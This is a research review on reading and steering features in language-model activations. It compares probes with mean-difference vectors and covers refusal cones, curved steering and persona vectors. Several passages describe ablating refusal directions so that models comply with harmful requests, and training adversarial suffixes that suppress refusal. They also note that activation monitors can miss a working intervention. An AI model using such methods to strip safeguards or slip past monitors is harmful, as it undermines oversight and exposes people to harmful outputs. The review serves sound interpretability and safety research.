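Researchers who analyse brain recordings met this problem before language model researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two recording channels. One picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best classifier gives the two channels equally large weights, 1 and −1. A surgeon who took the second channel's large weight as a sign that the brain signal comes from there could cut in the wrong place.

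Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish *filters* from *patterns*. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the channels, while a pattern describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. For a single signal, they prove that the pattern a follows from the filter w by

a ∝ Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data. In the worked example, this formula turns the detector (1, −0.9) into a multiple of (1, 0), the mean difference, and the same holds for Fisher's discriminant in general. Filter and pattern point the same way if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, but Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

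The causal inner product of Park and colleagues also uses a matrix to convert a reading vector into a writing vector, but it is meant to predict how an edit affects the model's output. A pattern only describes how the activations in the data differ when the feature is present, not how later layers respond to that difference. It is therefore a reasonable first guess at a writing vector, but it still needs a behavioural test.

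Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters and patterns in image classifiers by adding a concept to a picture and seeing how the activations changed. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed the defining body parts of synthetic birds. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, on all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true change in activations than a linear classifier's weights were. The classifier was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

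### Early comparisons in language models

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made the first well-known comparison for language models in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Using LLaMA 7B and the TruthfulQA benchmark, they edited the outputs of individual attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. For each head, they trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones, and the best probe was right 83.3% of the time on held-out examples. They then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate, using either the probes' own directions or the mean differences between true and false answers.

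Li and colleagues' main score multiplies how often the answers are true by how often they are informative, so a model cannot do well by declining to answer. The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probe directions and 42.3% with the mean differences. They searched for the best strength for each kind of direction, so steering more strongly along the probe directions would probably not have matched the mean differences. But the mean differences also disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text over four times as much as the probe directions did, so the experiment does not show which kind of direction improves the score more for the same side effect.

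Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, offered an explanation like the one in the worked example. If the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for an unrelated feature, logistic regression tilts the probe away from truth to reduce the interference, while the mean difference does not tilt. They proposed using the mean difference as the feature's direction and correcting for the covariance only when classifying, which amounts to reading with one vector and writing with another. Their probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and the mean-difference directions had a larger causal effect on the model's output than the logistic regression directions.

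*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports the same ranking with a different edit, which reflected activations across the plane perpendicular to a probe's direction. The mean difference again affected the output more than the other directions did. The AXBENCH results are consistent with this. But all of these comparisons test a few separate directions, and none of those described here holds the side effect equal.

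### From the detector to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed both problems. They built a continuous family of directions that runs from the discriminant to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets how much the direction ignores the covariance. As λ becomes very large, the direction approaches Δμ. When λ is small, the direction is almost fully corrected for covariance. Full correction is impossible because the researchers had fewer examples than the activations have dimensions, so Σ has no inverse. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the worked example, τ is 1, and setting λ = τ gives a direction along (1, −0.45), which has an AUROC of 0.87 and, with g = (1, 0.9), an effect of 0.54.

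They tested 14 directions from this family in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. The directions were for truthfulness, using labelled answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one, and for sentiment as the change in the log-odds of positive words against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

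Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect of each push as the change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To hold the side effect fixed, they compared the directions at the strengths that produced the same small divergence, so no direction could appear more effective just by disturbing the model more.

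In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, Δμ, the AUROCs fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to Δμ, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ, and no other direction clearly beat Δμ.

Assuming that g is parallel to Δμ, so that the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ, explains most of this. A direction's predicted effect is then its cosine similarity with Δμ multiplied by the strongest push the side-effect limit allows. The directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit allowed pushes along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along Δμ. For truthfulness in Llama, the predicted effect at 10τ was 74% of the effect of Δμ, which matched the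 measurement, but at τ the prediction was 38% and the measured effect was 21%. The predictions located the best steering directions correctly in all six cases, but underestimated their effect in Gemma and for sentiment.

The result does not depend on the choice of layer. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model. For each of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, they compared the set of directions statistically tied for best at probing with the set tied for best at steering. The steering set lay further towards the mean difference in 59 of the 60, and in 55 of those the two sets did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. Rotating the activations towards a direction, instead of adding it, gave the same ordering in the four cases where the rotation could reach the side-effect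 limit.

This is the strongest evidence that reading and writing work best with different directions, but it covers only two concepts, both milder than the sycophancy or deception that a defence would target. The truthfulness directions also come from the same benchmark as the test questions. The steering effect is a shift in probabilities that may be too small to change the answer the model gives.

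### The exception for sentiment

Sentiment at first looked like a partial exception. The best probe had 99 to 111% of the mean difference's steering effect, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference. If that held generally, a probe would often make a good steering vector.

Most of the exception disappeared in a control experiment. In the main experiment, the probes used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words plus the closing phrase. The control used the steering prompt for both probing and steering. The effect of the direction at λ = τ fell from 76–100% of the effect of Δμ to 22–54%. The advantage of an intermediate direction vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

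The control changed the length of the text as well as matching it, so it does not isolate the cause. In Llama it also moved the best probe to 32τ, much closer to the mean difference. Directions closer to the mean difference still steered better in all six combinations, but the loss from steering with a probe varies with the concept and even with the wording of the prompts.

### Carrying directions between models

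Sadeghi and Becker also asked whether a direction found in one model works in another. The models' activation spaces differ in size, so they fitted a linear map from each model's activations to every other model's, using only neutral text.

Probes and steering vectors transfer between models differently. A steering vector v is a change in activations, so the map M from model A to model B turns it into Mv. A probe w scores activations, so using A's probe in B requires mapping B's activations h back to A with the reverse map N and scoring them there. Since w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h, the probe to use in B is Nᵀw. Yao and colleagues describe the same difference for changes of coordinates within one model.

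Across 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the target's own steering effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. This comparison favours the probes, because AUROC near its ceiling falls little even when a probe gets worse. Measured by d′, the probes kept 65 to 79% and did better than the mean differences in only 9 cases. The 12 cases come from three models. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

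A control with Gemma gives stronger evidence on whether the two roles differ. Gemma's mean differences had almost no steering effect in Llama and Qwen when transferred by the rule for probes, between −13% and 7% of the effect of the target model's own vector. They had 62% to 81% of that effect when transferred by the rule for steering vectors.

### Information that the model does not use

A direction can carry information about a feature without affecting the output, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found with their robot-control probe. Fitting a probe can favour such directions. The discriminant multiplies Δμ by Σ⁻¹, which divides by the variance, so directions in which the activations hardly vary can get very large weights.

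Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked this out for probes that predict a number. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions. With n training examples, the weight that the probe gives to each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has λ = 0, and regression with the penalty is called ridge regression. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target. Another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, which could easily arise by chance. Ordinary regression gives the first component a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 10. Ridge regression with λ/n = 0.1 gives them weights of about 0.24 and 0.01.

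They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with people's birth years. The prompt was a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. For pairs of people, they replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the same component from the other person's. If the direction works, the model's prediction should move towards the other person's decade. With the ordinary probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best ridge probe it was 7.1, and with a direction trained directly on the outcome of such swaps it was 6.4.

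The ordinary probe was 85 degrees from the trained direction, while the ridge probe was 26 degrees from it. So a probe can come close to a good writing direction if the researcher chooses the penalty by its effect on behaviour. Increasing the penalty λ turns a ridge probe towards the vector of covariances between the activations and the target, which for a yes/no feature is the mean difference. In Llama, the best probe for writing came before that limit, similar to the intermediate optimum Sadeghi and Becker found in many of their tests.

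For Llama, a test on held-out data would have shown that the ordinary probe read less accurately than the ridge probe. Its error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on new ones, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. In a toy transformer trained on a simple random process, the same test would have favoured the ordinary probe, whose held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, even though the ordinary probe had virtually no effect on the output. A probe that reads more accurately, even on new data, can therefore be less effective at changing the output. The results cover only one language model, and the theory applies to probes for numerical targets, whereas most safety probes classify texts into two groups.

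Whether a model uses the information in a direction can also depend on its stage of training. *Steerable but Not Decodable* cites a study in which features became readable before they became steerable.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

The reverse problem is a direction that strongly affects behaviour when someone pushes activations along it but plays no part in the model's ordinary operation. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) raised this concern in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* In Emneby and colleagues' summary, an intervention can mislead when it pushes activations to values that never occur naturally, because this can activate pathways that the network never otherwise uses.

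A made-up example shows how such a direction could be mistaken for a read/write feature. Suppose the first entry of h is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but the later layers don't use it. The second entry is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would strongly affect the later layers, so g = (0, 1). The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 reads the feature perfectly, because v·h is 0.71 with the feature and −0.71 without it.

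The direction v also seems to write the feature. Replacing the component along v in an activation without the feature, (−1, 0), with the component from an activation that has it, (1, 0), adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The second entry goes from 0 to 1, so the behaviour changes. But the model never used v. The direction reads the feature only through the first entry, which the later layers ignore, and changes the behaviour only through the second, which is normally 0.

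Emneby and colleagues limit this risk by copying only values that the other person's activation has. That may not be enough, because in the example the component along v was a natural value, but the resulting vector (0, 1) never occurs naturally. The mean difference does not solve the problem either. In this case it is (2, 0), a direction that can be used to read the feature perfectly but not to change the model's behaviour.

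Using v is fine for changing the behaviour, provided the side effects are tolerable. But the swap would mislead anyone who wants to understand how the model normally produces the behaviour, or to block that mechanism. For this reason, the transfers between naturally occurring activations in the tool-choice experiments are stronger evidence than ordinary steering, though they do not rule out the problem completely.

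### Steering without decoding

The main evidence for features that are writable but not readable comes from *Steerable but Not Decodable*, which tested 12 tasks in base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In 10 pairings of task and model, steering worked but decoding through the model's output layer failed. The opposite happened in 3 pairings.

The steering vectors in the study are *function vectors*. Each is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding the vector for naming capitals to an early layer of the base Llama model made it answer correctly 88% of the time. Without steering, the correct answer was among the ten highest-ranked words in at most 5.6% of cases at any decoded layer.

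Decoding with the output layer tests only whether an intermediate activation already looks like a final one, so in a follow-up the researchers trained a small nonlinear network to find the answers. It succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases, and every decoder they tried failed in the other 5. They required each trained decoder to beat an identical one trained on shuffled labels. This precaution was sensible because a decoder could score over 80% on naming an object's colour just by learning which colours were common.

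Even the remaining 5 cases are weak evidence for features that can be written but not read, because the function vector seems to carry an instruction, such as "name the capital", while the study used the decoders to look for the answer, such as "Paris". Translating the vectors into words gave mostly nonsense, even where steering was over 90% accurate, which fits this interpretation. A fairer test would be to train a probe to detect which task the model is carrying out. The probe might well succeed, since the vector is a mean difference between prompts that set the task by example and prompts that do not.

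The study better supports the narrower claim that a monitor that translates activations into words could miss a working intervention in one model and detect a similar one in another. In Llama and Gemma, successful steering often left almost no trace that the output layer could decode from the intermediate layers. After steering towards capitals in the base Llama model, the correct answer was among the top ten words in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. Mistral behaved differently. In its chat version, steering towards an object's colour raised the corresponding figure from 1.2% to 91.8%.

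Gemma 3 provides clearer examples of vectors that work much better for writing than for reading. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, its mean-difference vectors had AUROCs of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but still steered both. The features were readable, since other directions in the same layer reached 0.97 and 0.98.

### What a single direction costs

Because the best directions for reading and writing differ, a developer who uses one vector for both loses some performance, though the loss can be small. For truthfulness in Llama, the direction at 10τ had an AUROC only 0.0065 below the best probe's 0.960. Its steering effect was 74% of that of the mean difference, compared with 21% for the best probe. It would be reasonable to call the direction at 10τ a read/write feature in the strict sense.

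A developer who has built a probe can compute a first candidate for a separate steering vector with almost no extra work, because the mean difference comes from the same labelled examples as the discriminant. Testing what that vector does to the model's behaviour takes more work.

Sadeghi and Becker tried this combination on PopQA, a set of factual questions, to make models say "I don't know" instead of giving wrong answers. They steered along the mean difference between questions that a model could not answer correctly in six attempts and those it could. On errors where the model's answers varied between attempts, steering raised abstentions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. It also made the models abstain on 7, 3 and 1% of the questions they had answered correctly. A random direction with the same side effect raised abstentions on the varying errors by 7, 9 and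 1 points. On errors that the model repeated consistently, steering added only 2 to 5 points.

The researchers then steered only when a probe flagged the question. This cut the loss of correct answers from 7% to 2% in Llama and from 3% to 0.8% in Qwen, while keeping 65% and 84% of the gain on uncertain errors. Steering had caused little loss in Gemma. When both methods lost the same number of correct answers, steering only the flagged questions gained more than steering all of them: 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

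The advantage came from steering selectively, which may not have required reading the activations. A gate based on the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer did better than the probe in Llama and about as well in Gemma. This feature also did not clearly need separate vectors for reading and writing. The probe direction steered almost as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, and noticeably worse only in Llama.

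## The view that a single fixed direction is often the wrong object

A developer who reads a feature with one vector and writes it with another still assumes that each job has a single vector that is right for every input. Several research groups dispute this. Some propose replacing the vector with a larger set of directions or with an edit that depends on the input. Others propose training the model to keep chosen features in known places, so that nobody has to search for them.

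### Several directions for one behaviour

Arditi and colleagues chose one refusal vector per model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for more than one. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the direction by gradient descent. A direction scored well if ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

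They then trained whole *cones* of directions. A cone contains every vector that one can build from non-negative multiples of a few basis vectors:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The basis vectors are orthogonal, and the training also scores random vectors from inside the cone. The researchers found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in small models.

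A cone can arise even if the model has only one mechanism for refusal. Suppose the later layers add two entries of an activation, and the model refuses if the sum exceeds 1.5. A harmful request gives (1, 1), with a sum of 2. Ablating the first entry leaves (0, 1), with a sum of 1, so the model complies. Ablating the second entry, or any direction between the two, also makes the model comply. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the later layers respond to only one direction, (1, 1).

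Orthogonal directions can also affect each other, because ablating one in the early layers may change how strongly the other appears later. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with the mean difference and a trained direction orthogonal to it. So they defined a stricter condition, *representational independence*, under which ablating either direction must leave the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that came close to this condition and still controlled refusal, although each new one worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions at once made the model comply more often, and ablating four or more increased compliance more than ablating the mean difference did.

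This is good evidence that refusal has several partly separate sources, but weaker evidence that they stay separate, since the two entries in the example are independent and are still added into one sum. The search may also have favoured similar directions, because the researchers trained all of them towards the same target answers, which they had generated by steering with the mean difference.

If a behaviour occupies several dimensions, an edit can act on all of them at once. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) does this with an operator that covers a concept's whole subspace and uses the correlations among activations to damp the noisy dimensions.

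### Different inputs, different edits

A fixed vector can also fail because inputs differ in the change they need. Suppose half the inputs need a displacement of (2, 0) and the other half need (0, 2). The mean difference is (1, 1). Adding this vector moves each input half the necessary distance and one unit sideways. Doubling its strength moves each input the full distance, but also two units sideways.

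Steering results vary a lot between inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the average effect was in the intended direction for every type of prompt used to build the vector, but 29 to 43% of test examples moved in the opposite direction, depending on the prompt type.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to curvature in the space of activations. They trained autoencoders to compress activations for four concepts, then used them to estimate the shortest path between two activations that stays where activations normally occur. The ratio of this path's length to the straight-line distance should be 1 in a flat space, but it was often well above 1 and differed between concepts. However, the straight-line distance is measured in the autoencoders' compressed coordinates, so the ratio may partly reflect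 how the compression stretches the space. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree, which can raise the ratio.

In a second test, which is easier to interpret, the researchers sorted the activations without a behaviour into clusters and computed a steering vector for each cluster. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), these vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the overall mean difference.

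Their steering method uses kernel principal component analysis, which describes each activation with new coordinates that include products of its entries. The method takes a step in a fixed direction in these coordinates, then approximately converts the result back to the original space. A straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the original space, so the same step changes the activation differently for different inputs. The table compares the largest effects of this method with those of the mean difference. The first four rows give the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The last four give the increase in a trait score out of 100, which another language model assigned to free writing.

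| Behaviour or trait | Phi-3.5-mini, mean difference | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, mean difference | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
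| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, some by a wide margin. In free writing, which is closer to how people use assistants, it won three, lost four and tied one. In Phi, the mean difference barely changed the multiple-choice answers, so the large gains there may be partly due to a weak baseline. Both models have under 4 billion parameters, and comparing the largest effects does not control for side effects.

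A simpler approach keeps the edit linear but chooses among several vectors. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups activations with a concept into two to six clusters, does the same for activations without it, and pairs clusters across the two sets to get one direction per pair. While the model runs, the method adds the direction that best fits the current activation. Across six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, it improved the combined score for true and informative answers on TruthfulQA by an average of 9.9% over the best fixed method. The pairing step favours directions that resemble one another, so the method refines the mean difference more than it replaces it. The best layer for steering also seems to vary between inputs, and *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose it.

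### Many vectors with the same effect

When a steering vector works, it is tempting to conclude that it is the model's own direction for the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one vector. Let o be the model's logits, the scores that it converts into next-word probabilities, and let J be the matrix of their sensitivities to each entry of h. For a small push,

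o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The set of all such v₀ is the *null space* of J. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two entries, steering with (1, 5) has the same effect as steering with (1, 0).

The proof assumes that the layers are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that changing the activations affects the output. It holds only within the linear approximation. It also requires J to have a null space, which it may not have, because a model has far more words in its vocabulary than entries in its activations. J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ is undetectable only if it lies in the null space for every prompt.

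Venkatesh and Kurapath infer a large null space from finding that activations in Llama 3.1 8B varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But this measures where activations vary, not which changes the later layers ignore. They also used 200 prompts, so they could not have found variation in more than 199 dimensions in any model.

In their main experiment, they added random orthogonal directions to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, and scored the outputs with classifiers. The scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B, which they count as negligible. But the vectors were equivalent only by this measure. Adding an orthogonal vector of equal length moved the logits 54 to 84% as far as the original steering had in Llama, and 85 to 105% as far in Qwen.

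Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared mean differences with vectors from principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were more than 120 degrees apart but produced similar scores. That could mean both vectors changed sentiment equally well, or neither changed it much. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* independently reports a similar result, in which different types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but had similar average effects.

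One working vector is enough for steering, but the choice of vector matters when it is also used to read. In the example above, (1, 0) and (1, 5) write equally well, but a score computed with (1, 5) depends mostly on an entry unrelated to the behaviour. A successful steering test is therefore no evidence that the vector can detect the feature. Further assumptions about how concepts vary across texts can narrow the choice. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes conditions under which each concept has a unique steering vector, up to scale.

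### States that no prompt produces

Steering may also put a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove one version of this claim in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, so the activations they produce at any layer are a finite set of points in a continuous space. A prompt could produce a steered activation only if that activation landed exactly on one of those points.

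The theorem requires the following:

- The model's activation functions are real-analytic, meaning that each equals its Taylor series near every point. GELU and tanh qualify.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- The steering vector is either random or a mean difference from a fixed set of prompts, with at least two in each class.

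Under these conditions, the probability that a steered activation equals any prompt's natural activation is zero. Someone could choose a vector to match the activations at one token position, but they would then almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem rules out only exact equality, so a change in the billionth decimal place would satisfy it, and different activations can lead to the same answer. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones, and their proof does not cover the rounded numbers that real computers use. In three models of up to about 1 billion parameters, they compared each activation with those that every token in the vocabulary would produce at that position. Natural activations matched those of the right token almost perfectly. Steered activations were well away from those of every token, and the nearest token was usually the one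 already in the prompt.

Text can move a model's activations along a direction without reproducing a state that steering produces. Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes that, when added to harmful requests, greatly reduced the activations' component along one of the independent refusal directions they had found.

In practice, how close a steered activation stays to natural activations matters more than whether it matches one exactly. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven answers form a loop. They moved the activation from one day to another, in a straight line or along the loop. Along the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in order,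 but on the straight line, which cuts across the middle, it jumped between non-neighbouring days. Over four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved paths when steering a model's numerical predictions.

Both routes in the weekday experiment begin and end at the same points, so the curve helps only in between. This matters more for partial changes, such as making an assistant slightly less agreeable, than for switching a behaviour fully on or off. It is unknown whether behaviours such as deception form similar curves. For any directional defence, though, tests of the ordinary model may miss what happens when it is steered, so developers need to test the model with the intervention running.

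### Training features to be readable and writable

A developer can choose a direction and train the model to use it, instead of searching for one in a finished model. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reserved 16 of the 3,072 entries in the residual stream of Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. They assigned one to four entries to each of five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A topic's entries should take a fixed positive value when the model's answer needs that topic and be zero otherwise.

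Training had two stages and used about 100 million tokens of synthetic text. In the first stage, the researchers inserted the correct values at every layer, so the model could learn to use them before it had to produce them. In the second, they stopped inserting the values and penalised the model for any difference between its own values and the correct ones. They added this penalty to the usual loss for predicting text and gradually increased its weight.

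The model learned to produce clear signals from the fifth layer onward, and overwriting them changed what it wrote. When asked for a funny story with "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With "animals", "dogs" and "programming" all on, it wrote about a dog learning to code. These are read/write features in the strict sense, because the same entries both show the topic and control it. But the evidence for control is limited to example completions, with no success rate over many prompts.

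Ye and Cui expected the model to ignore the reserved entries and keep using its own representations. To look for those representations, they trained probes on the other 3,056 entries. Average accuracy on the five topics was 71.9%, compared with 82.3% for probes on all the entries of the original model. For finance, a topic without reserved entries, it fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. Their explanation is that a second copy of the topic information wastes space that the model could use for something else. The first training stage probably contributed too, since it supplied information that helped predict the text and so rewarded the model for using it. The probes still found a good deal of topic information outside the reserved entries.

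Performance fell only slightly at this scale. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 on a standard test, to 12.04 with 64 reserved entries, and to 12.22 with 128. For safety applications, getting labels may be a bigger obstacle than this loss in performance. The researchers knew which topics each text needed because they had chosen them before generating it. Training a feature for deception would require reliable labels for when the model is deceiving someone.

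Other projects build in control at an earlier stage. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), each concept's direction is a parameter of the model, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards. *Steerable by Design* (2026) pretrains a 3-billion-parameter model for steering and tests it on 100 concepts held out of training.

Training can also make a feature readable without making it writable. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, attached linear classifiers to a hidden layer and trained them together with the model to detect chosen content, such as which words had recently appeared. The model minimises

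L = L_text + w·L_heads

where L_text is the loss for predicting text, L_heads is the classifiers' loss and w sets the balance. Dingeto then discarded the classifiers and fitted new probes, so that a private arrangement between model and classifiers could not inflate the result.

In Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 for up to 64 chosen words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training. With a well-balanced loss, training for 64 words raised prediction loss by 0.010 nats, which is within the noise. Ye and Cui's increase in perplexity for 16 entries is equivalent to about 0.011 nats, though on a different model and test. Further training without the classifiers eroded the benefit within a few hundred steps, but retraining the classifiers periodically prevented this with about a tenth of the computation.

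Replacing the activations at the trained layer barely changed the model's behaviour, with an effect of about 0.003, so Dingeto claims only that the method makes stored content checkable, not that the model uses it. The contrast with Ye and Cui suggests that a detection loss is enough to make a feature readable, but that making it writable also requires training that leads the later layers to use it. Nobody has yet tested this by running both methods on the same model and features.

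### The case for keeping one direction

Researchers who use single directions can reply that the alternatives need more data and computation and often gain little. Computing a mean difference takes only one pass through the model per example, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its geometry is easy to interpret. Raval and colleagues used 8,000 to 10,000 generated conversations per behaviour, and their method must convert the activation to the new coordinates and back for every token. Training can also improve a fixed vector while keeping it a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues trained one by gradient descent, and across seven models, ablating it caused a drop in TruthfulQA accuracy that was on average about 40% smaller than the drop from ablating the mean difference.

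The best evidence that one direction can be enough comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, despite its title. The researchers computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests too vague to answer and requests for abilities that the model lacks. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet in Gemma 2 9B, steering along any of them made the model refuse 92 to 100% of the prompts that it should refuse and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in style, from terse confusion to moral judgement. The comparison is coarse because the model refuses nearly everything at such strengths, but weaker steering showed much the same trade-off between correct and unnecessary refusals.

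The directions differed more clearly when ablated. Ablating a direction computed from a single set of prompts stopped at most 74% of refusals of harmful requests in Qwen 7B, 39% in Llama 3 8B and 14% in Gemma 2 9B, and most of these directions stopped far fewer. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 87%, 70% and 81%, respectively.

The earlier example, in which the later layers add two entries and the model refuses if the sum is above 1.5, shows the same pattern. A strongly harmful request might give (2, 2). Ablating either entry leaves a sum of 2, so the model still refuses, while ablating the direction halfway between them brings the sum to 0. One well-chosen direction is enough here because the later layers add the two entries.

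The same ablation would not be enough if either entry could trigger a refusal by itself. It would change (4, 0) to (2, −2), and the first entry would still be above 1.5. Preventing refusal would then require removing both dimensions, although one would still be enough to cause it. Additional directions are therefore a bigger problem for a defence that suppresses a bad behaviour than for one that induces a safe behaviour such as refusal.

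## Evidence on character traits and the assistant persona

A character trait such as malice is a harder test for a single direction than refusal is, because a trait can affect everything an assistant writes, while a refusal is usually over within a few sentences. Researchers have decent evidence that two broad features can be both read and written: how far a model has moved from its default assistant persona, and the general malice that some models acquire during fine-tuning. For most narrower traits, they have shown that steering changes the model's answers, but have done little to test whether the same direction would detect the trait in ordinary use.

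### How to extract a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, mainly for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information). Their procedure is automatic and needs only a description of the trait:

1. A language model writes questions that might bring out the trait, along with two opposed sets of system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). One set tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it not to.
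2. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of prompts.
3. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the program discards answers that did not follow their prompt.
4. The program averages the activations over the tokens of each answer and takes the mean difference between the two groups.

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) extracted a persona vector for altruism in Qwen2.5 7B, using 50 moral dilemmas with five instructions to be altruistic and five not to be. They kept a pair of answers only if the judge gave at least 50 to the altruistic answer and less than 50 to the other. The choice of model that writes the prompts seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) compared several prompt-writing models for vectors in Llama 3 8B, and larger ones improved the steered model's score on a personality benchmark only slightly.

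### Reading and writing single traits

In *Neural Transparency* (2025), the score along a trait's persona vector rose roughly linearly with the strength of the trait in the system prompt, tested at five levels with five prompts each. Sun and Zhang found that instructions to be altruistic raised both the judge's ratings and the scores along the altruism vector. Selfish instructions produced about the same scores as no instructions, so either the model was already selfish by default or the vector does not measure selfishness.

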